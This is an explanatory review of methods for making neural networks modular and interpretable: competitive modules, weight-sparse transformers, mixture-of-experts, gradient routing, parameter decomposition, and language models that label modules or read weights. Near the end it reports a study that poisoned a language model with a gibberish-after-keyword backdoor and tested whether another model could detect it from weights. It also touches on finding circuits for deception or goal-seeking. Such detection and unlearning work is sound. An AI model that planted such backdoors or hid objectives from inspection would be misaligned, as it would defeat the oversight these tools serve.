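total loss = task loss + 0.1 × routing loss

The sharpness term, which is the entropy of activity across modules for each image, averaged over images, favours one module responding much more strongly than the others to each image. The balance term uses the entropy of the average activity instead, and favours different modules responding most strongly to different images. Without the balance term, a module that happened to respond slightly more at the start would be the strongest on more images, learn from them and become the strongest on still more, until the other modules were unused.

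In a layer with two modules of two neurons each and τ = 1, suppose one image produces activities (3, 4) in module A and (0, 1) in module B. The energies are then 5 and 1, the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02, and the entropy is 0.09. If a second image swaps the two modules' activities, the average probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, with entropy 0.69, and the routing loss is 0.09 − 0.69 = −0.60. If both images favoured module A equally, the two terms would cancel and the loss would be zero.

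The network then sets every module except the winner to zero, during both training and use. The classification loss therefore updates only the winning module in that layer. In most experiments, Rossigneux and Haroun also let the modules compete for size. The neurons lie on a ring, each module covers a bell-shaped stretch of it, and a module can widen its stretch only if others narrow theirs.

The main experiments used a small convolutional network with three hidden fully connected layers, fc1 to fc3, each with 512 neurons. It classified ImageNet-100, which contains 100 of ImageNet's classes. With four modules in fc2, accuracy was 57.84%, compared with 58.77% for an ordinary network and 57.67% for one trained with the clusterability loss. To measure specialisation, Rossigneux and Haroun calculated the mutual information between an image's class Y and its most active module Z:

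I(Y; Z) = Σ p(y, z) ln [p(y, z) / (p(y) p(z))]

This is zero if the module gives no information about the class, and at most ln 4 (about 1.39) with four modules. It was 0.649 with Sparse Competitive Modules, but below 0.05 with ordinary training and with the clusterability loss.

In terms of classes, a person who knows nothing about an image has 100 equally likely options. If four modules divided the classes perfectly, knowing which module won would cut this to 25. It actually cuts it to the equivalent of 52 with Sparse Competitive Modules, but only to 96 in the ordinary network and 95 with the clusterability loss.

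The winning modules also match categories that a person would recognise. Classes from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as they would by chance. When Rossigneux and Haroun trained separate networks with four and eight modules, 28% of the class pairs that shared a module in the four-module network also shared one in the eight-module network, twice the chance rate. So a network with more modules tends to subdivide the same broad groups.

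### How much of the mutual information the loss builds in

The routing loss is the negative of the mutual information between an image and its module, which measures how much the image determines the module. It is calculated from the soft probabilities, and training pushes the mutual information towards its maximum of ln K. The loss doesn't use the labels, so any even division of the images would minimise it equally well, including a division by brightness or background colour.

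The sharpness term is also easy to satisfy without specialisation, through the same kind of rescaling that can raise C. Doubling all the activity in the earlier example makes the energies 10 and 2 and reduces the entropy from 0.09 to 0.003, without changing which module wins.

The link to classes must therefore come from combining the classification loss with the rule that only one module responds. If a module receives only some of the images, classifying them is easier when they come from a few similar classes. The link is an empirical finding, since the loss does not explicitly require it. With four modules, about 46% of the maximum possible information concerned the class, and the rest distinguished between images of the same class.

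The comparison with the other two networks is less meaningful. In Sparse Competitive Modules, the most active module determines everything the next layer receives. In the other networks, all four blocks stay on, and nothing in training gives the most active one a special role. A block could be essential for recognising dogs without having the largest total activity when a dog appears, so the low figure for the clusterability loss does not rule out specialisation.

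A high figure does not guarantee that the modules work on their own either. Rossigneux and Haroun trained a version with the routing loss but left all the modules on. The winning module still depended on the class, but the network did badly when only that module was left on, because each module had learned to rely on the others.

Meng and colleagues found a sharper contrast in language models, though they calculated mutual information differently, from the size of each domain's gradients in each module. They compared their method with a version that kept its initial random assignments. In the 160-million-parameter model, mutual information was 1.39 with random assignments and 1.46 with learned ones. But removing a module raised the loss on its own domain by 0.190 with learned assignments and by only 0.010 with random ones. Training each module mainly on its own domain may be enough to produce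 high mutual information, whichever weights the module contains.

### What ablation adds

Rossigneux and Haroun also ran an ablation test, which does not depend on activity alone. For this test, they trained networks with four modules in both fc2 and fc3. They assigned each class to the module that won most of its images. They removed one module at a time and compared the drop in accuracy on that module's classes with the drop on all other classes.

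| | Ordinary network | Clusterability loss | Sparse Competitive Modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, fc2 | 0.036 | 0.049 | 0.649 |
| Drop on own classes, fc2 | 32.22 points | 37.40 points | 22.38 points |
| Drop on other classes, fc2 | 21.64 points | 15.50 points | 11.39 points |
| Gap, fc2 | 10.58 points | 21.90 points | 10.99 points |
| Gap, fc3 | 6.77 points | 13.89 points | 18.15 points |

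In fc2, Sparse Competitive Modules have 18 times the mutual information of the ordinary network but almost the same ablation gap. The clusterability loss gives barely more mutual information than ordinary training but twice the ablation gap. In fc3, Sparse Competitive Modules have the largest gap of the three.

The ordinary network's gap of 10.58 is the baseline. Rossigneux and Haroun matched each class with the block that responded to it most often, so removing that block should hurt performance on that class more than average even in a network that wasn't trained for modularity.

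The raw gap may be slightly unfair to Sparse Competitive Modules, because removing a module did less damage overall. In fc2, the drop on a module's own classes was 2.0 times the drop on other classes, compared with 1.5 times in the ordinary network. The clusterability loss still did better, at 2.4 times.

Rossigneux and Haroun point out that the clusterability loss divided the classes very unevenly. One of its modules had 69 of the 100 classes in fc2, and one had 86 in fc3, while each of their own modules had between 23 and 28. The uneven split could inflate the gap, because a module that has only three classes is matched with the few that depend on it most. The module with three classes in fc2 had a gap of 55 points. But the module with 69 classes had a gap of 14 points, still larger than the average for Sparse Competitive Modules. A fairer test would give every module the same number of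 classes before comparing the gaps.

All the ablation figures come from a single training run per method, so differences of a few points could be chance. Golechha and colleagues' revised verdict is that the clusterability loss does not make modules more specialised. The mutual information supports this, but the ablation gaps are some evidence against it, because with the loss they are about twice those of the ordinary network in both layers.

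None of the three networks comes close to a clean double dissociation. With Sparse Competitive Modules, removing a class's own module from fc2 reduced accuracy on that class from about 59% to about 37%, so other modules could often take over. Accuracy on other classes fell by 11 points, presumably because the network had also selected the removed module for some of their images.

### Layers, tasks and shared computation

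The method worked better in later layers. With modules in fc1, accuracy was 57.16%, against 58.80% for the matching ordinary network, whereas modules in fc2 or fc3 did not reduce accuracy in the same set of runs. Rossigneux and Haroun suggest that features in fc1 are still too general for one module to do without the others. The method also worked on ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, with accuracy within one percentage point of ordinary training.

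They acknowledge that they made at most three layers modular, usually only one, which is too few to claim that they recovered complete circuits. All their networks classified images, and they name language models as a next step.

Language models may also be harder to divide this way. Modules that compete for inputs specialise in kinds of input, so a natural label would be "active for pictures of dogs", which describes when the module is used but not what it computes. If only one module responds at a time and all must respond equally often, a computation that every input needs, such as working out the grammar of a sentence, cannot belong to one module. The network would have to repeat it in every module or do it in a layer that the loss does not divide.

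## Other ways to get separable parts

A network can also get separable parts without a modularity loss. Researchers have tried removing most of its weights, sending each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks, choosing which examples train which weights, and splitting the weights of a trained network into components.

### Weight-sparse transformers

If a neuron has only a few connections, a person can follow all of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which nearly every weight is exactly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell from 100% during training, reaching about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limited the network's activations so that about a quarter were nonzero at a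 time.

This should reduce superposition. A transformer's layers are connected by a running total, which is a long list of numbers called channels. A neuron in these models has only a few connections, too few to spread a feature over many channels.

The models learned to predict Python code. To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes the model needed to still do the task well. A node is a neuron or a single channel that a layer reads or writes. They froze every node outside the set at its average activity on ordinary code. They measured the circuit's size by counting the nonzero weights that connect the nodes in the set.

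At the same overall loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense ones. The clusterability loss produced a far smaller difference, though on different networks and tasks. Deleting only a circuit's nodes badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark. These two neurons and the two channels of the attention head have 41 connections in all, so someone could plausibly trace the circuit without knowing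 the task in advance.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Two open brackets among 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) give an average of 0.1, and so does one open bracket among ten. If this explanation is right, the model should close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two, because the extra text lowers the average. Gao and colleagues tested long nested lists, and the model did close them incorrectly, as did dense models of similar ability. This correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's size.

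The bracket circuit was harder to isolate. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components left out of the description by Gao and colleagues have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. Each of the three circuits they studied by hand took a researcher about a day, and they chose all three because the circuits looked simple.

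### The cost of sparse weights

Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but makes it worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same shrinks its circuits and makes it better at predicting code. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and do not expect the method ever to produce an interpretable version of a leading model. Training and running their models takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as it does for dense models of the same ability.

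Their alternative is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activity at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar edit for Python's colons had a weaker effect. Both tests used dense models with four layers.

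Gao and colleagues suggest training such a sparse partner only on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or goal-seeking. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on leogao's 2025 forum post about the work, asked how the method would scale to the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. A mesa-objective would be circuitry of this kind, and none of the 20 tasks resembles it.

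### Whether pruning finds the circuit the model uses

A small circuit that gives the right answers may still work differently from the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple children's stories and pruned them to find a circuit for each of three tasks. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of the tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

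Drori then tested pruning on a task the model had no reason to compute, predicting "is" after a sentence with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about ten nodes. So pruning can find a working circuit for a function that the model presumably never learned.

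Nodes also changed their meaning. One responded to male names in the original model but to female names after pruning. In another circuit, the attention head that found the name in the original model spread its attention evenly over the sentence after pruning.

The most worrying test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", meaning Leo. In every sentence used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time. Drori pruned it 100 times with different random settings, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct word almost no probability on same-gender sentences.

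This is the same problem as the red doors, except that here the interpretability tool picks the wrong rule. A researcher who read one of these circuits would accurately describe a rule that the full model does not follow. If pruning can replace one rule with another that fits the same examples, it could also replace one objective with another that fits them.

Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but suspects that freezing them at their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, would have been more faithful. The results are evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training. They are also relevant to the smaller circuits that Golechha and colleagues reported, which were also produced by pruning.

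In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without choosing tasks. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed in a large body of text, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They counted a weight as interpretable if restoring it only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text. One weight, for example, mattered at the words "import" and "from".

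The strictest test required the rule to hold reliably across ten new samples of text. The share of nonzero weights that passed was 15% in the model from Gao and colleagues, 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, 1.5% in Drori's dense model and 0.4% in Pythia-70m. (The paper's abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12% to 31%.) Sparse training evidently makes individual weights easier to describe, but most nonzero weights still have no rule that passes. Most of the rules depend on one token or its immediate neighbours, and they describe when a weight matters, not what it computes.

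### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A small component called a router gives every expert a score based on the token's current representation x. The layer then runs the K experts with the highest scores and adds their outputs:

output = Σᵢ pᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the K chosen experts

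where Eᵢ is expert i and pᵢ is a weight computed from its score. If three experts score 2.1, 1.7 and 0.4 and K is 2, the token goes to the first two. Developers use this design mainly to save computation. Unlike the blocks in Sparse Competitive Modules, which compete by how strongly they respond, most experts never process the token at all. Training usually includes an extra loss that spreads tokens among the experts, for the same reason that Rossigneux and Haroun needed a balance term.

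Some researchers have designed mixture-of-experts models for interpretability. One is Monet, which Park, Ahn and colleagues call a mixture of monosemantic (single-meaning) experts. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) says earlier work, including Monet, observed that mixture-of-experts models tend to be more monosemantic but did little to explain why. Its model, MoE-X, changes the router, which ordinarily learns only what helps performance, so that it favours experts whose activity is easier to interpret.

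The design does not determine whether an expert specialises in a topic, in particular tokens or in a type of computation. The router receives a representation of one token in its context, so it can sort tokens by spelling, grammar or subject matter. As with Sparse Competitive Modules, a description of an expert's inputs would leave out what the expert computes, and two experts that receive tokens from different topics might perform the same computation.

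The evidence for monosemanticity concerns neurons more than experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from neuron activations whether a concept is present. In mixture-of-experts models, a probe that read one neuron inside an expert was often almost as accurate as one that read many. Single neurons did much worse in dense models. This suggests that there is less superposition inside experts, but a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. An expert may also do many unrelated jobs even if each of its neurons has one clear meaning. The title of *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) states a different view, that a path through the experts has a single meaning even though each expert has several. If so, labels would need to describe paths rather than individual experts.

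Gao and colleagues think routing could complement sparse weights. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token might be able to have more nonzero weights without returning to superposition, and they would like to see weight-sparse mixtures of experts.

### Gradient routing

In all of these methods, training determines what each part does, and researchers have to find out afterwards. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud and colleagues (2024) instead choose a region of the network in advance and let only certain examples train it.

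During backpropagation, gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a number that depends on the example and the place in the network. Usually the number is 1, which lets the gradient through, or 0, which blocks it. These numbers, called masks, don't have to cover every example or every connection. The forward pass is unchanged. Cloud and colleagues describe the implementation as straightforward and efficient.

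Where the mask acts makes a difference. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives an input of 1 through a weight of 2, so its activity is 2, and passes this on through an outgoing weight of 3. If the gradient at the output is 1, then

gradient for the incoming weight = 1 × 3 × 1 = 3

gradient for the outgoing weight = 1 × 2 = 2

Cloud and colleagues mask the gradient at the neuron's activity. This changes the first number to 0 but leaves the second at 2, so the example still trains the outgoing weight. It also stops the gradient from reaching earlier layers through this neuron. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies both effects as weaknesses, because knowledge leaks into weights that should not receive it and the remaining weights get altered gradients. Its method, selective gradient masking, blocks the updates to the weights themselves, so both numbers become 0 and the gradient continues to earlier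 layers unchanged.

*Beyond Data Filtering* trains a network so that unwanted knowledge can be removed later. Examples containing that knowledge update only a designated set of weights. On all other examples, the network runs with those weights set to zero, so it learns to work without them. After training, developers delete those weights.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the same idea to an existing mixture-of-experts model. It freezes the parts that all tokens share, such as attention, and trains only the experts and routers. Text with hazardous knowledge updates a few target experts, and general text updates the original ones. For general text, the method also sets the target experts' scores to minus infinity before routing, so the model can't use them. The paper argues that hazardous knowledge already in the original experts will decay because training no longer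 reinforces it there. But no step directly erases that knowledge, so it fades only as far as training on general text overwrites it.

To use gradient routing, the researcher must know which data to route. Part of the labelling is therefore done before training starts, since a region trained only on virology texts will contain whatever the network learned from them. Like Qi and colleagues' class labels, the method cannot reveal a function that nobody anticipated. In the red-door mazes, every training example fits both objectives equally well, so the researcher could not pick out examples to route to a region for the bad objective.

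### Splitting weights into components

Parameter decomposition leaves training alone and works on the finished network. It writes the weights as a sum of components and looks for a sum in which each input needs only a few of them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. If θ stands for all the weights and P₁ to P_C for the components, training the decomposition minimises three losses:

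faithfulness = average squared difference between θ and Σ P_c

minimality = difference between the network's output and the output using only the top few components

simplicity = Σ |s|ᵖ over the singular values s of the active components, with p between 0 and 1

The top components for an input are those with the largest attributions, which are gradient-based estimates of how much each component affects the output. The singular values in the third loss measure how many separate directions a component's matrices use, so penalising them favours components that read from and write to few directions.

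A toy network shows why this can handle superposition. It has five inputs, usually with only one active, and has to reproduce them after squeezing them through two neurons:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each of the five columns of W is a direction in a two-dimensional plane, and after training the columns form a regular pentagon. Suppose each has a squared length of 1.45 and every bias in b is −0.45. If only the third input is active, with a value of 1, then WᵀWx is 1.45 at the third output, 0.45 at the outputs for the two neighbouring corners and −1.17 at the other two. Adding the bias and applying ReLU gives 1 at the third output and 0 everywhere else.

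If we replace W with a matrix that keeps the third column and has zeros elsewhere, the third output is still 1.45 − 0.45 = 1 and the others are still 0. For this input, the network needs only one column of its weights. The natural components are therefore the five columns. Dividing up the neurons could not give five modules, because there are only two neurons and both help represent every input. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, would give at most two components.

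Braun and colleagues recovered the directions of these columns almost exactly. The average cosine similarity between a true column and its best matching component was 0.998, though the components were about 11% too short. The result was fragile, and this tiny network required an adjustment to the method. On a version with 40 inputs and ten neurons, the similarity was 0.996 without it.

They also trained a network to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons and found a component for each function. When they spread the 50 neurons over two layers, the components spanned both, but more of them mixed two functions. The ability to span layers is an advantage over modules that lie within one layer, if it also holds in larger networks.

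### From toy networks to a language model

Every component in the first method is as large as the network itself, so decomposing 28 million weights into 10,000 components would take 280 billion numbers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that needs fewer computing resources, is less sensitive to its settings and avoids shrinking the components, but tested it only on models slightly larger than those used before.

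Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended that version to a full language model. Like its predecessor, it splits each weight matrix W into very simple pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads one direction, v, from the layer's input and writes one direction, u, to its output. A subcomponent of a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix takes 3,840 numbers to describe, compared with 2.4 million for the full matrix. The directions don't have to line up with individual neurons, so the method can in principle separate computations that lie along mixtures of neurons, like those Saha and colleagues found.

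A small extra network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each position in the text, from 0 to 1. Training keeps these values as low as possible. If a subcomponent's importance is g, scaling it by any number from g to 1 should leave the model's predictions nearly the same. Important subcomponents must therefore stay, but unimportant ones can be partly or fully removed.

Being able to ablate pieces in any combination matters because the effects of two pieces can cancel out. If one adds 3 to a word's score and the other subtracts 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 3. A test that only removed both together would make them look unimportant. One of the method's developers suggests, in a comment on Drori's post, that pruning goes wrong in this way by deleting nodes that matter but whose effects cancel.

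Trying all combinations is impossible, so the 2025 version samples them at random. The 2026 version also uses gradient steps to search for the ablations that do the most damage. It adds one more loss, because two unrelated pieces that write the same direction can merge:

u v₁ᵀ + u v₂ᵀ = u (v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

The merged piece still reads one direction and writes one, so it looks simple. The new loss multiplies the number of positions n where a piece is important by log₂(1 + n). Two pieces that are each fully important at 100 different positions add about 1,332 to the loss in total, while a merged piece important at all 200 would add about 1,530, so keeping them apart gives a lower loss.

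The language model had four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. Bushnaq and colleagues split its 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, 205 of those 10,000, or about 2%, were important at a given position.

Those subcomponents do not fully reproduce the model. The original model's loss was 2.71. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raised it to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. With random ablations, the loss was 2.84. The predictions held up when a search for damaging ablations ran for about 20 steps, but collapsed when it ran for 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not survive every possible attack, but they leave open how robust it should be.

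More encouragingly, the method ended up using between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents whether it started with half the usual number or four times as many. The number of parts therefore seems to depend on the network, whereas in most clustering methods the researcher has to choose it.

The subcomponents also cross architectural boundaries. An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier ones. Bushnaq and colleagues found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent in the second layer that together direct attention to recent tokens. Removing their interaction destroyed this attention in every head where it was substantial. Someone who treated each head as a module would have found several partial copies of one computation.

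Those two subcomponents were important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions. This matters because the method relies on different inputs using different computations. If two computations take part in every prediction, the losses do little to separate them, so their separation depends mostly on the limit on what one subcomponent can read and write.

Each subcomponent also belongs to a single matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues can group subcomponents into larger components that span layers, but they seldom did, because most subcomponents already made sense on their own. They studied circuits by tracing how subcomponents affect each other in tasks such as closing brackets. They also edited by hand the weights behind the model's predictions about emotions.

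Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim raise the more basic concern that a learned decomposition may reflect its own training objective as much as the network's computation. Requiring the decomposition to survive ablations is meant to address this, and the figures above show how well it has worked so far.

Computation is still an obstacle. Vigouroux and Sharkey say in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that decomposing large models requires vast amounts of it. Their version finds only the components that process chosen inputs and puts everything else into one catch-all component. They used it to extract the part of a small language model that handles CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. This takes less computation, but researchers again need to know what to look for.

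### Requirements and results compared

| Approach | Needs labels? | Changes training? | Handles superposition? | Whole circuits or parts of one layer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers | Not for training, but finding a circuit requires examples of a task | Yes, at 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Reduces it without removing it | Circuits across layers, if pruning is faithful |
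| Interpretable mixture-of-experts models | No | Yes, through the architecture and the router | Probably reduces it inside experts | Experts within one layer |
| Gradient routing | Yes, for the data to be routed | Yes, through masked gradients | Does not address it within a region | Any region the researcher chooses, including several layers |
| Parameter decomposition | No, except for chosen inputs in the targeted version | No | Yes, by design | Components across layers in toy networks; parts of single matrices in the language model |

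## Having a language model label the modules

With all of these approaches, someone still has to describe the parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: breaking a network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing the hypotheses. The 2020 proposal had a language model form the hypotheses but included no way to test them.

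### Weights, examples and experiments

Riggs and Gurkenglas imagined giving a module's raw weights to the labeller, the language model that writes the descriptions. Most later methods instead give the labeller examples of text that activates part of a network, and a few give it the results of experiments.

An example from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, helps to compare them. A part of a language model is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". A single neuron could compute this as

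h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

where x₁ is 1 if the current word is "stop", x₂ is 1 if the previous word is "don't" or "won't", and both are otherwise 0. The neuron's activity h is then 1 if both conditions hold and 0 if not.

The weights determine how h depends on x₁ and x₂ for every input, including those that never occurred in training. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) makes the general point that a network's weights and architecture together fully specify its behaviour. But the labeller cannot tell from the numbers 1, 1 and −1 that x₁ stands for "stop". To find that out, it would have to trace x₁ back through the earlier layers to the words.

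Examples give a labeller direct evidence of the meaning, since "stop" would appear in all ten passages if it were shown ten with high activity. But those passages alone would not show whether "don't" was necessary or just common. Examples also don't show what the network does with h.

Experiments can answer both questions. Putting "stop" after "please" leaves h at 0, which shows that the previous word matters. Setting h to zero in "don't stop" shows which predictions depend on h. However, experiments only cover what the experimenter tries, so one who never tried "won't" would write too narrow a label.

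### The 2020 exchange

Readers of the proposal doubted that a language model could label modules from their weights. Language models at the time learned to continue text as their training data would. One reader pointed out that GPT-N would therefore have to predict that a correct description was more likely than other text to follow a module's weights. It might never learn to do so if its training data contained nothing as hard to produce as such a description, even if humans could write one in theory.

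The reply was that a future GPT might learn the task from a better prompt, or that a curated set of examples might be enough. The reader answered that such a prompt might not exist, and that people could curate examples only if they could already describe the modules of a powerful language model in practice.

Another reader disputed the claim that turning code into comments should be fundamentally no harder than turning comments into code. This reader would find writing code to a specification boring, but would be very unhappy commenting someone else's code. The reader predicted that the project would produce comments that were "painful to parse", and gave a 10–30% chance that it would need some new insight. The respondent accepted that estimate.

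### Reading weights in 2026

There was no good evidence on these questions until November 2026. Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his collaborators reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could work out from a small network's weights what the network did (Hindustan Times, *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*). *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-day project at the Alan Turing Institute that repeated and extended the experiments.

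Their most impressive result concerns a network that plays Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball into bricks. Astra had written the weights, so the network was never trained. Goworek and colleagues then gave the weights, the rules and the game's source code to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each to translate the network into a Python program. The models could analyse the weights with code but not run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The network ignores the bricks. In both translations, two neurons track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

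GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, also translated the network perfectly, although its own Breakout network scored only 14 points, against about 500 for Astra's. Reading was easier than writing in this case, which supports Riggs and Gurkenglas. But only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights were nonzero, and Goworek and colleagues conclude that it is in effect a program compiled into weights. Reading it is like commenting on well-organised code, whereas a trained network isn't compiled from a program.

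The models did worse on trained networks, although Astra and Opus 5.5 named the right game for all of Takehi's game-playing networks. Their accuracy fell to chance when the weights were shuffled, so they were using the weights. But each input to these networks corresponded to a known square on a 10 by 10 grid, and the prompt explained which inputs showed the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. A person can also see the layout of each game in a simple plot of the first layer's weights.

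Goworek and colleagues therefore trained networks on three games of their own. In their version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra found all nine holes and named the game in all three runs. But it said the player collects moles by stepping on them, and it mistook the action that whacks a mole for one the player avoids. In another game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship while dodging the ship's bullets. Astra described the layout almost exactly, but it missed that the ship fired the bullets and called the game Frogger every time.

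*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) found similar errors with image classifiers. Ahmed gave Opus 5.5 every weight of networks with about 125,000 parameters and allowed it no tools. For a CIFAR-10 network, Opus 5.5 correctly found that the last layer separates four of the ten outputs, the vehicles, from the other six, the animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, it found the two groups in their new positions but named the classes in the data set's usual order, so it labelled the aeroplane output "bird".

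Another network classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Opus 5.5 described its inputs as animal photographs and labelled one output "frog", although that output was promoted by a feature that responded most strongly to trees. Even when Ahmed shuffled a network's weights, Opus 5.5's best guess for the dataset was CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence.

These errors closely resemble the failure the first reader predicted in 2020, in which a familiar description is more probable than the correct one. Ahmed ran most of his tests only once and on one model, so they do not show how common such errors are. But Astra repeatedly answered Frogger, which suggests that the problem is not limited to Opus 5.5 or to images.

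A module's inputs may be a bigger obstacle than its size. If a researcher divides the input matrix of an MLP layer in the smallest GPT-2 into four equal modules, each contains 192 × 768 = 147,456 weights, only slightly more than Ahmed's networks had. But the module's inputs are the mixed activity of earlier layers, not pixels or squares on a grid, so the labeller would lack the information that helped Astra most.

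### Whether a labeller needs human examples

Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford University, thinks Astra probably has these abilities only because its training data included earlier experiments by people doing the same thing. If he is right, that supports the first reader's objection, because the model needed examples of such work. Goworek and colleagues suspect that the abilities came from additional training of existing base models, perhaps reinforcement learning on programming tasks, though they add that newer models have probably also been trained on more interpretability research. Reinforcement learning would weaken the objection, because it rewards answers that work, whether or not they resemble text in the training data. A model might therefore learn to interpret weights without ever seeing a module paired with its description. Neither explanation has direct evidence.

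*Weight Oracles* (2026) offers a way to train without curated examples. It fine-tunes a language model with 3 billion parameters to predict a small transformer's output from its weights, using a different transformer at every training step. Running each transformer gives the right answer, so nobody has to interpret the transformer. Accuracy stayed at 45% until the method split the computation into explicit steps, and then reached 99.0% on transformers the model had not seen.

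Besides having the weights, the model therefore had to carry out a long calculation correctly. This is a good reason to give a labeller a calculator, as *Computation, not weight access* (2026) does for models with no special training for the task.

Predicting a network's output is different from describing its function. To train a labeller to write descriptions, researchers can build networks whose functions they already know and use those as training examples. This answers part of the 2020 objection, because people still need to know the right labels but do not have to work them out by reading weights. It does not establish whether the labeller would be right about an unfamiliar module in a large language model.

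The first tests on language models are discouraging. Goworek and colleagues trained two models with 190 million parameters and poisoned one so that it wrote gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra was given only the weights, as text. It picked out the poisoned model in all ten runs when the poison was present throughout training, but in only seven of ten when the poison came at the end of training, which could be chance. Astra never found the keyword. For the model poisoned at the end, it mostly concluded, wrongly, that training had taught the model to stop writing early. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for reading, repairing and writing weights, describes the ability as in its "infant phase".

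### Explain, then simulate

Labelling from examples has a longer record. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2, and most later methods follow the same pattern. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. GPT-4 reads five excerpts of 64 tokens each in which the neuron was most active, along with its activity on each token, and writes a short explanation.
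2. GPT-4 receives only the explanation and some new text, and predicts the neuron's activity on each token from 0 to 10.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity.

If aₜ is the actual activity on token t, sₜ is the predicted activity, and ā and s̄ are their averages, then

score = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(sₜ − s̄)²)

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the neuron's activation, and 0 means they have no linear relationship to it.

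Bills and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to all 307,200 neurons in the MLP layers of the largest version of GPT-2. They reported that over 1,000 explanations, about 0.3% of the total, scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than humans did.

Scores rose when GPT-4 suggested counterexamples and revised an explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them, and when more capable models wrote the explanations. They also rose when the network being explained was trained with a different activation function, the fixed nonlinear function in each neuron. This last change is closest to the 2020 proposal, because it makes a network easier to label by changing how it is trained.

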